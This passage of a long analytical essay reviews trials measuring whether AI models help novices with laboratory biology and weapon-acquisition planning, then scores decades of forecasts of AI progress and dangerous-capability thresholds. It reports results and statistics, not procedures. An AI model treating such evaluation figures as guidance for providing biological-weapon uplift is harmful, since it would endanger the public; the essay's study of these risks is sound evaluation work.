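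| The same, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the main outcome could easily be due to chance (p = 0.76). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Its lead in growing cells was not quite statistically significant among all participants (p = 0.059) but was significant among those with good attendance (p = 0.025). The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner.

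Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of those steps.

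The outside predictions in the table came from a separate survey, which Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The respondents were 30 forecasters with excellent records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. On average, they overestimated what novices could do even without AI, and they expected AI to add 15 percentage points.

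### How much a null result can show

Because so few participants succeeded, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled a novice's odds of completing the core tasks, the success rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 12%. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds.

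Suppose a reader thought beforehand that a doubling and no effect at all were equally likely. A non-significant result had a 64% chance of occurring in the first case and about a 95% chance in the second. Knowing only that the result was not significant, the reader should still give the doubling a 40% chance:

0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 40%

So the trial is fairly strong evidence against a dramatic effect of mid-2025 models on novices, and weak evidence against a moderate one. An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory also found a small, non-significant benefit, but it had only ten participants.

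Both sides of the argument about skill can cite these results. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells within eight weeks, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult, so Jia and colleagues seem to be right about basic techniques. Yet about 95% of participants failed to complete three tasks in a laboratory that someone else had equipped, supplied and paid for. Participants also did not have to join the tasks into one continuous process, so even the nine who succeeded had not produced an integrated system on their own.

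### Better plans and the same results at the bench

Desk-based trials have found much larger effects. In 2025 Anthropic had people plan how someone might acquire a biological weapon, and those using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, though they did worse than the models alone.

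The gap can't be due to weaker models, because participants in the laboratory trial could also use Claude Opus 4. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two kinds of trial, concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

The benefit may carry over to the laboratory but be too small to detect. Suppose 25% of people without AI and 63% of people with it can produce a workable plan, and one in ten people with a workable plan can carry it out. Then 2.5% of people without AI succeed, compared with 6.3% of people with it. AI still multiplies the success rate by about 2.5, but in groups of 77 that is roughly two people against five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

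The benefit of AI may also fade as people work. Participants in the laboratory had eight weeks and unlimited attempts, so someone with a poor plan could find out what was wrong and fix it, which a person at a desk cannot do. If the benefit does fade, AI saves time without changing who eventually succeeds, as the faster progress in growing cells suggests.

The scoring also gives a plan points for each thing it gets right, even though a single mistake can make an experiment fail. If a procedure requires ten correct decisions, a planner who goes from three to eight has improved 2.7-fold, but both plans would still fail.

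We can't tell from the laboratory data how much each of these matters. The pooled estimate's upper limit, 2.62, is just high enough to include Anthropic's figure, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. But it would be a mistake to multiply the risk of an attack by a ratio from a planning test.

Desk trials are also much easier to run with many participants. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study of a pre-release model in which 527 teams of non-specialists worked on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear problems. With a sample that large, researchers can measure precisely how much the plans improve, but they can't learn what would happen if the teams tried to carry them out.

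### Wrong advice or clumsy hands

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) suggests that the models themselves caused many of the failures in the laboratory study. Many people had taken the study's result as proof that tacit knowledge protects us. The newer analysis examined the AI group's chat transcripts and notebooks for one of the core tasks. Before doing any hands-on work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, which is a computational problem.

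In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had asked for the correct ones, and 12 of those 56 (21%) completed the task. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues counted only 29 people who used both the right pieces and a method that could work, so the success rate at the bench was 12 out of 29, or 41%. Poor bench skills therefore explain fewer of the failures than the original analysis suggested.

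If all 60 had started with correct choices and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have completed the task, twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Of the 29 who had chosen correctly, 17 still failed. Bad advice and lack of skill both mattered, and better models directly remove only the bad advice.

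Rodriguez and colleagues find that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. Both improvements matter for novices, who ask badly worded questions and can't recognise a wrong answer. The 2025 result has become less reassuring because models have improved a great deal since, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

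However, better advice doesn't guarantee better laboratory results. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants may have needed to see someone do the work. The 1.4-fold estimate applies to the summer of 2025, and a new trial with current models would show how much of the gap has closed since then.

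### People who already have the skills

Trained people are also more likely to succeed than novices. They can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, and they already have much of the practical skill that the novices lacked. Most of the experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated actors, such as a disgruntled virologist with AI, than about an untrained person. But trained people may gain less from AI, since they know more to begin with.

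On balance, planning tests suggest that AI helps trained people at least a little. In 2024 OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. With access to GPT-4, the experts' answers scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale and the students' scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a 2026 Anthropic trial with 33 doctoral-level biologists, those with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1 and those with only the internet averaged 0.37, but even the best plan was not fully workable.

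Neither trial took place in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues checked whether participants with more biology experience gained more from AI and found no clear sign of it, but all their participants were near-beginners. A September 2026 survey of working scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT gives some indirect evidence. It found that researchers use AI heavily but that AI helps them less in the laboratory, as Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. If that is also true of secret work, AI would shorten a skilled team's planning and analysis more than its experiments.

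The novice trial's result could therefore be wrong in either direction for trained people. Skill may also affect the number of attacks less than researchers in this area assume. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and related fields every year, yet Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history. With so few attacks, it is hard to say whether a lack of knowledge prevents them.

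## Scored forecasts of AI capabilities

Forecasters overestimated how well novices using AI would do in the 2025 laboratory trial, but on most other AI questions resolved since 2022, they underestimated how fast AI would progress. In the 1950s and 1960s, several of the field's founders expected machines to match human intelligence far too soon.

### Human-level AI, 20 years away

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 predictions, made from the 1950s onwards, of when a machine would think as well as a person. The most common answer was 15 to 25 years from the time of the prediction. Experts' predictions contradicted one another and looked no different from non-experts' predictions or from earlier predictions that had already failed. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that such a machine would come in 1978. By 1970 his guess was about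 1994, give or take ten years, so the wait he predicted had grown from 16 years to 24.

Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original sources and found real overconfidence about AI between 1956 and 1973. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but a computer first beat the champion in a match 40 years later. The familiar story of early hype is still partly wrong, because some of the best-known quotations are unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the same article got Alan Turing's name wrong.

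Muehlhauser also cites a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists. 27% expected machines with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take longer. The last group was the largest, but about six in ten respondents were too early, since no such machine existed by 2022. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and the boom of the 1980s mostly involved narrow commercial software.

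The written record also comes from a narrow set of people. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of one collection of 65 forecasts came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Several prominent founders' forecasts were far too early, but we know much less about what their colleagues expected.

### Surveys of AI researchers

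In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would have an even chance of reaching each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander graded the answers in 2023. By his count, in Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, six of the forecasts had been too early and six too late. The researchers had even picked the right year for a high-school history essay. (The years in Alexander's table suggest a slightly less even result, with seven or eight too early, depending on how one treats a difference of six months.)

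The even split in 2023 could not last, because the researchers had predicted much later dates for several milestones. They gave 2066 as the date when AI would prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals, but AI was doing that by 2026. The forecast was 40 years too late, a bigger error than any of the twelve Alexander had counted.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same wording and mostly different people. This time nine milestones came sooner than the researchers expected and none came later. In 2023 the errors could only be in that direction, because none of the researchers' dates was earlier than 2024. The size of the errors is better evidence of inaccuracy, since the researchers had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. Some had already happened when the researchers answered, such as expert-level poker in 2019.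 ChatGPT reached five others three months after the survey, though the researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years.

| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Simple sorting program in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Beating the best players of Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Theorems for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |
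| Bestselling novel | 2046 | 2032 | Open |
| Every task better and more cheaply than humans | 2061 | 2060 | Open |

Alexander suspects that many researchers don't calculate a date. They choose a number of years that sounds right, such as six for something hard but not impossible, and would give the same number whenever they were asked. If the milestone then comes in 2023, the 2016 forecasts will seem accurate and the 2022 forecasts will seem far off. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later, which is halfway between what this habit and real forecasting would produce.

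Forecasts shift with small changes in wording, which supports his suspicion. When Grace asked in 2016 about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, the median answer was 2061, but it was 2138 when she asked about every occupation instead.

The distant forecast dates then moved much earlier. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. That date was 13 years earlier than the one given 14 months before, though it had moved by only one year over the previous six. AI Impacts, Grace's research group, reports that expected dates for human-level performance moved earlier by one to five decades, depending on the question.

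### The 2022 tournament

Specialists in AI might simply be bad at forecasting, so it helps to compare them with people who are good at it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, to forecast risks to humanity and related trends. Of its 172 questions, 38 have now come due. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

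| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we treat the olympiad result as a yes-or-no question, the specialists' Brier score is 0.84 and the superforecasters' is 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1.

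The same forecasters expected climate technology to advance sooner than it did. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air was 32 times the actual amount, and the specialists' was 60 times. So the forecasters were not cautious about technology in general. Their errors follow the older divide between information and physical technologies, except that this time they expected software to advance later than it did.

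The specialists' lead on AI also disappeared when the institute looked at all 38 questions, with the two groups almost equally accurate. Neither group's individual members beat a formula that extended the current trend, or one that assumed no change. For AI, a forecaster with no theory of how technologies converge might have done well by extending the trend.

### Forecasts a year or two ahead

Newer forecasts have shorter horizons and more precise questions. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly readers of the newsletter AI Digest, predicted five benchmark scores for the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares them with the results:

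| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

A forecast was too late if the result was higher than predicted. By that standard the group was nearly right twice, clearly too late twice and somewhat too early once. The group was unusual in that half of its members expected machines to be able to do every human task by 2030. But members with later timelines predicted the benchmarks just as well, so accuracy did not depend on believing that AI will soon transform the world.

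*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the best-known scenario of rapid AI progress. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, graded its first predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found in February 2026 that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised this to about 75% in July. At those rates, something that the scenario placed a year away takes 16 to 18 months. Because seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, they averaged within each subject before averaging across subjects. Weighting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% in February. The scenario was too early, but by much less than most critics expected.

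The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of software task, in hours of expert human work, that an AI model could complete 80% of the time. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, publishes this measure, and the best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

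In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared several groups' forecasts over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public were furthest behind events. AI researchers did better but still predicted advances too late, while company leaders mostly predicted them a little too early. A reader who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Todd says his own forecasts were also too late, and his mistakes help explain the other late forecasts. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast and slow trends, but progress continued on the fast one.

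### Mathematics

The largest errors were about mathematics. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% by September 2026. On Tier 4, which has the hardest problems, the best score was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier.

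Part of this error comes from how scores rise. Todd realised too late that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. If a model's score on Tier 4 problems had risen from 5% to 97.6% over 14 months, with its odds of solving a problem growing by the same factor each month, that factor would have been about 1.6. The score would have been only 12% after two months, and a forecaster who extended a straight line from 5% through 12% would have expected 54% after 14 months. Forecasters who think in percentage points will tend to predict middling scores too late, and may predict scores near the top too early, because the last few problems can take a long time to solve.

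Forecasts were even less accurate for unsolved problems. In December 2024 more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026 AI solved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The median forecast had been for 30 years ahead, which was 28 years too late. Todd, who had followed the subject closely, had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

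LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) records the reasons forecasters gave a year before the result. The median expert put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help solve one, at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Forecasters with low estimates wrote that such problems need "deep conceptual breakthroughs" or that AI would need entirely new architectures, and pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. Those with high estimates cited olympiad medals, rising FrontierMath scores and a January 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half.

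The solution in that last forecast came only two months after the end of his range, though OpenAI published it. He had inferred from medals and benchmark scores that a great open problem would be solved, which is close to a convergence argument, and he was correct. Mathematics may be unusually favourable to such arguments. A proof needs no laboratory or factory, and the system can check its own steps, so less can go wrong between having the skills and getting the result.

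The formal questions may still not count an AI's solution to a Millennium Problem. The prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires that the AI work independently and that the solution be published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median answer of its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

A smaller disagreement is also close to being settled. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reports that in 2025 Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably matched skilled forecasters on the institute's own benchmark (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Ten professionals still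 finished slightly ahead of the ten best bots in a contest that summer, though the difference could easily be chance (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the professionals individually beat every bot, so Cowen's date may turn out slightly too early, but it looks about right, and Silver's looks far too late.

### Doing the whole job

In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports that no model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. However, two Claude models matched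 a contractor at analysing a data centre.

A system can average 82% and still fail every task. For example, a report with four good sections and a misleading conclusion earns most of the marks, but someone has to redo the conclusion before it is usable. In the terms used for self-driving cars, the benchmarks measure components or, at best, an integrated system in a tidy setting, while Epoch was testing for a usable capability.

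Nobody seems to have recorded forecasts of this test, so it can't be scored as a miss for anyone. A few predictions about AI doing people's jobs have been graded, and most were too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven of the most prominent public claims. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only the prediction of a mathematics olympiad gold medal came true. The four that failed were predictions that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that, by 2025, AI would write 90% of code, join the workforce as agents and be smarter than any human.

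The ledger's method exaggerates the pattern because, like Albright's, it can't detect forecasts whose dates were too late. Its compilers also chose claims because they were prominent. The State of AI Report, an annual review by investors, has a larger record, with about ten predictions a year. By its own count, 33 of its 69 forecasts were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong, which is a modest score for predictions only twelve months ahead.

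The evidence is better on the speed-up of AI research, the step that *AI 2027* depends on. The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, now thinks it predicted this speed-up too early. It cites a randomised trial by METR in which open-source programmers took longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Anthropic's technical staff later estimated, from their own impressions, that AI had doubled their coding speed. Even a real doubling would speed up research as a whole by much less, because researchers also have to wait for computing power.

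Revenue is the main evidence on the other side, since customers presumably pay for AI because it is useful. The 421 forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they had passed $100 billion by July. But people will pay for a tool that does only part of their work well. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees there has been none.

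So part of the apparent change in direction since the 1960s is a change of subject:

| Made in | What people forecast | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–1970 | Human-level AI (a few founders) | Too early |
| 2016 | 32 specific tasks | Mixed by 2023, with some large errors too late since |
| 2022 | The same tasks, and benchmarks | Mostly too late |
| 2024–2026 | Mathematics, coding and revenue | Mostly too late |
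| 2025 | *AI 2027*'s overall pace | Somewhat too early |
| 2016–2025 | AI replacing workers (loud public claims) | Too early |

AI's founders forecast a machine that could do everything a person can, whereas most of the scored forecasts since 2016 concern a single skill with a clear test. Nobody has yet shown that recent forecasts of a machine with all human abilities are too late. Comparing the 2016 and 2022 surveys with later events is fairer because Grace kept the questions the same, and that comparison shows a real change.

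None of the current forecasts of general AI has resolved yet. In spring 2026 the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AI could outperform a professional in the top tenth of their field at nearly all desk work for a reasonable cost. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. That date leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen before 2100, so an expert with these median views would give even odds by a later date, around 2057 if we interpolate between the published percentiles. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is now speeding up AI research.

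### Dangerous thresholds

AI progress on tests of dangerous knowledge came earlier than forecasters predicted, as it did on other benchmarks. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the troubleshooting questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% in their own specialties.

Shortly before that result, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts on biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the test. Most said after 2030. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that o3 had done so by April 2025, only months after the survey and more than five years earlier than most participants had predicted.

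AI companies also set thresholds of their own, at which they promise stronger safeguards. The 2025 survey included four questions about the risk levels that OpenAI used. OpenAI's safety reports on its models give the dates of the changes:

| Change in OpenAI's risk level | Median forecast for 2025 | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, low to medium | 65% | January 2025, with o3-mini | 0.12 |
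| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | February 2025, with deep research | 0.16 |
| Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear, medium to high | 30% | July 2025, for biology and chemistry, with ChatGPT agent | 0.49 |
| Persuasion, medium to high | 40% | Void, because OpenAI dropped the category | None |

The three scores average 0.26, about what answering 50% each time would have scored. Two of the three forecasts were on the right side of 50%, and the biological one was the clear mistake. Epoch's analysis of the forecasters' reasons suggests that many doubted AI would invent new kinds of threat. They were right, but they did not expect AI to meet the threshold the other way, by giving real help to people with basic training. Some had also assumed that OpenAI would be reluctant to report a higher risk.

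Anthropic introduced its own stricter biological safeguards, called ASL-3, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, two months before OpenAI did the same. That year, *AI and biological risk* forecast late 2025 as the point at which AI could help novices acquire a biological weapon, a few months after the two companies acted. OpenAI went a level further for cyber capabilities in February 2026, when it began to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as high-risk, but the 2025 survey did not cover that level.

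Companies that act when they can't rule out a danger will declare a threshold before, and perhaps long before, anyone could demonstrate the capability it concerns. Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed the new safeguards, but had not determined that it did. OpenAI also described its step as a precaution, and had no definitive evidence that its model could help a novice cause severe harm. The results of the laboratory trial fit the interpretation that declarations come before demonstrable capability.

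Forecasts about the same group of technologies can therefore err in both directions. Biosecurity experts' forecasts for a written virology test were too late, but they expected too much of AI in the laboratory. Parry and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted the laboratory results better than the biosecurity and virology experts, although superforecasters had predicted AI benchmark results less accurately than specialists in 2022. Their caution about AI made their forecasts more accurate in the laboratory study but less accurate on the benchmarks. The benchmark forecasts were too late, but it would be a mistake to adjust every AI forecast toward faster progress for that reason.

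### Harm events

Very few forecasts of harm from AI can be scored yet. The 2022 tournament had some short-range questions on biological and nuclear weapons, but most concerned unlikely events that did not happen, so anyone who predicted no change scored well. In the 2025 survey, some people expected job losses and safety worries to cause a surge in public alarm. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. This question measured public reaction to AI, so the result is little evidence about harm itself.

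Forecasts of larger harms cannot be scored yet. Experts and superforecasters on the LEAP panel think a major harmful event caused by AI is more likely than not by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In the earlier biological study, the median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% in 2028. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team by early 2026. AI had already done so, so an expert who stood by both answers should have adopted the higher one. But when forecasters later saw the results of the laboratory trial, most slightly lowered their estimates for 2028. They also expected only twice the risk even if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

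It will be hard to tell which estimate was better. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% if the yearly risk stays at 0.3%, and 86% if it stays at 1.5%. A reader who thinks the two figures equally likely today should still give the higher one a 47% chance after ten such years.

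## How selection, open deadlines and prevention distort the count

A total of the forecasts that were too early and those that were too late across all these fields would mean little, because how a forecast turned out partly determines whether it gets onto a list and when anyone can score it.

Lists of failed alarms and of experts who dismissed a breakthrough contain misses by design. Muehlhauser complains in his essay for Open Philanthropy that most arguments about whether long-range forecasting is feasible rest on similarly selected examples. Optimists cite a few forecasts that look prescient, and skeptics cite a few that failed badly.

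### Rutherford, Szilard, Fermi and the Wrights

The best-known examples of wrongly dismissed technologies come from nuclear physics and flight. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky used them to argue that a major invention often seems decades away shortly before it arrives. The philosopher Toby Ord used the same cases in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival. He concluded that eminent scientists' denials are a reason to doubt a technology, but "not to bet our lives against it". A LessWrong post, *Failures in technology forecasting?*, largely accepts this conclusion but argues that the cases are weaker than they look.

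In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The remark annoyed the physicist Leo Szilard, who soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction while walking through London. Ord writes in his main text that this happened the next morning, but allows in a footnote that it may have been later.

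Rutherford's claim was narrower than the quotation suggests. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) gives a version in which he limited it to "the means at present at our disposal". He was discussing machines that fired protons at atoms, and only about one proton in a hundred million had any effect, so the machines used far more energy than they released. He was right about that method, and in 1936 he told an audience that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities" if someone could produce them using little energy. Gwern's *Technology Forecasting* warns against generalising from one hopeless route to all others.

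Rutherford may also not have said what he believed. A physics blog post, *Advent calendar #23* (2011), quotes the historian John Jenkin's view that Rutherford deliberately played down atomic energy because he feared a terrible new weapon. Around 1930 he had told a senior British defence official that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence, though Badash and colleagues can't tell whether he meant it seriously. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford's public remark is a reason to distrust experts' public statements, but it is little evidence of how well they forecast.

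*Failures in technology forecasting?* adds that Rutherford's error is less surprising because his remark provoked the discovery. That helps explain why the discovery followed so soon, but anyone who had relied on his remark would have been just as badly surprised.

Szilard's record is more mixed than the story implies. He applied for patents on a chain reaction in 1934 but expected the wrong elements to sustain it. He nearly gave up in the last days of 1938, when he asked the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent because his latest candidate, indium, had failed. By then, chemists in Berlin had already made the crucial discovery by splitting uranium. About a month later, he cabled London to ignore his request.

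In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", and when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said 10%. Less than four years later Fermi ran the first nuclear reactor, so his forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81. One bad score doesn't show bad judgment, since one in ten of the things he gave a 10% chance should have happened. To check his judgment, we would need the other ideas he gave a 10% chance, and nobody collects remarks about ideas that came to nothing. He did choose his words badly, since most people would take "remote" to mean much less than 10%.

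The evidence about Wilbur Wright is weaker still. Yudkowsky wrote in his 2017 essay that Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. The figure is a thousand years in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky co-wrote. The fifty-year version comes from Wright's 1908 recollection of a private remark.

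Even if he said fifty years and meant it, the forecast may have been reasonable. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compares such forecasts to rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. The expected wait is always 20 rolls, even just before the roll that comes up 1. If the arrival of powered flight was similarly unpredictable, with an average wait of fifty years, it had about a 4% chance of happening within two.

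### How many other experts were wrong?

Suppose experts confidently dismissed 1,000 technologies during the twentieth century. They would have made ten mistakes if they were wrong 1% of the time, and 500 if they were wrong half the time. A writer could find four examples either way, so four examples are almost no evidence of the error rate. *Failures in technology forecasting?* makes the same argument and notes that Ord, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell draw on the same few cases.

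The examples do show that confident dismissals can be wrong, and Ord needs little more than that. A reader commenting on the post also notes that selected examples can set a minimum rate of surprises. If there have been only about a hundred inventions as important as flight and nuclear weapons, and those two took almost everyone by surprise, the rate is at least 2%.

A fuller record of opinion about atomic energy shows how much the choice of quotations matters. From the statements that Badash and colleagues collected, someone could make either of these lists:

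| Year | Dismissive | Hopeful |
|---|---|---|
| 1933 | Rutherford: "moonshine" | Ernest Lawrence: "purely a matter of marksmanship", though he was unsure of success |
| 1934 | Albert Einstein: "fruitless", according to a headline | Lev Landau: a reaction in which neutrons release more neutrons would be enough |
| 1935–36 | Niels Bohr: the goal seems more remote as knowledge advances | Frédéric Joliot-Curie: scientists will learn to cause explosive chain reactions |

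The people in both columns were among the best physicists in the world. Landau's conditional forecast was right, but it gave no date for the discovery of such a reaction. In 1924, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane expected usable atomic energy to come after travel to the moon, but it came more than 25 years before.

### Deadlines that have not passed

Suppose ten of twenty warnings have come due and seven of those ten missed. The miss rate so far is 70%, but it will fall to 35% if all ten open warnings come true, or rise to 85% if they all fail. The ten that have come due also include most of the warnings with short deadlines, so they aren't a random sample.

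Philip Tetlock's work on expert forecasts shows how open deadlines can mislead. According to Open Philanthropy, when he published his book in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts he had collected had come due, and none of the 25-year forecasts had. The book's "long-term" results mostly cover three to five years, yet people have cited it as evidence that experts do no better than chance beyond five years. When the 25-year nuclear forecasts finally came due, the specialists had done well.

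Open deadlines can also bias a count the other way, making forecasts look too late, as they did with Grace's 2022 survey of AI researchers. If researchers predict 2060 for a hundred AI skills and ten arrive by 2026, all ten forecasts that can be scored by then are too late, whatever happens with the other ninety. This is one reason to be careful with the recent run of AI forecasts that were too late.

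The best remedy is to count only groups of forecasts whose deadlines have all passed, but the result then describes forecasters of twenty or thirty years ago.

### Dangers that nobody warned about

Suppose that five of twenty warnings come true and that five other dangerous technologies arrive without any warning. A study that starts from the warnings will show a 25% success rate but miss the five technologies nobody warned about, which are half of those that arrived. To count them, researchers would have to list the dangerous technologies first and then search for earlier warnings about each.

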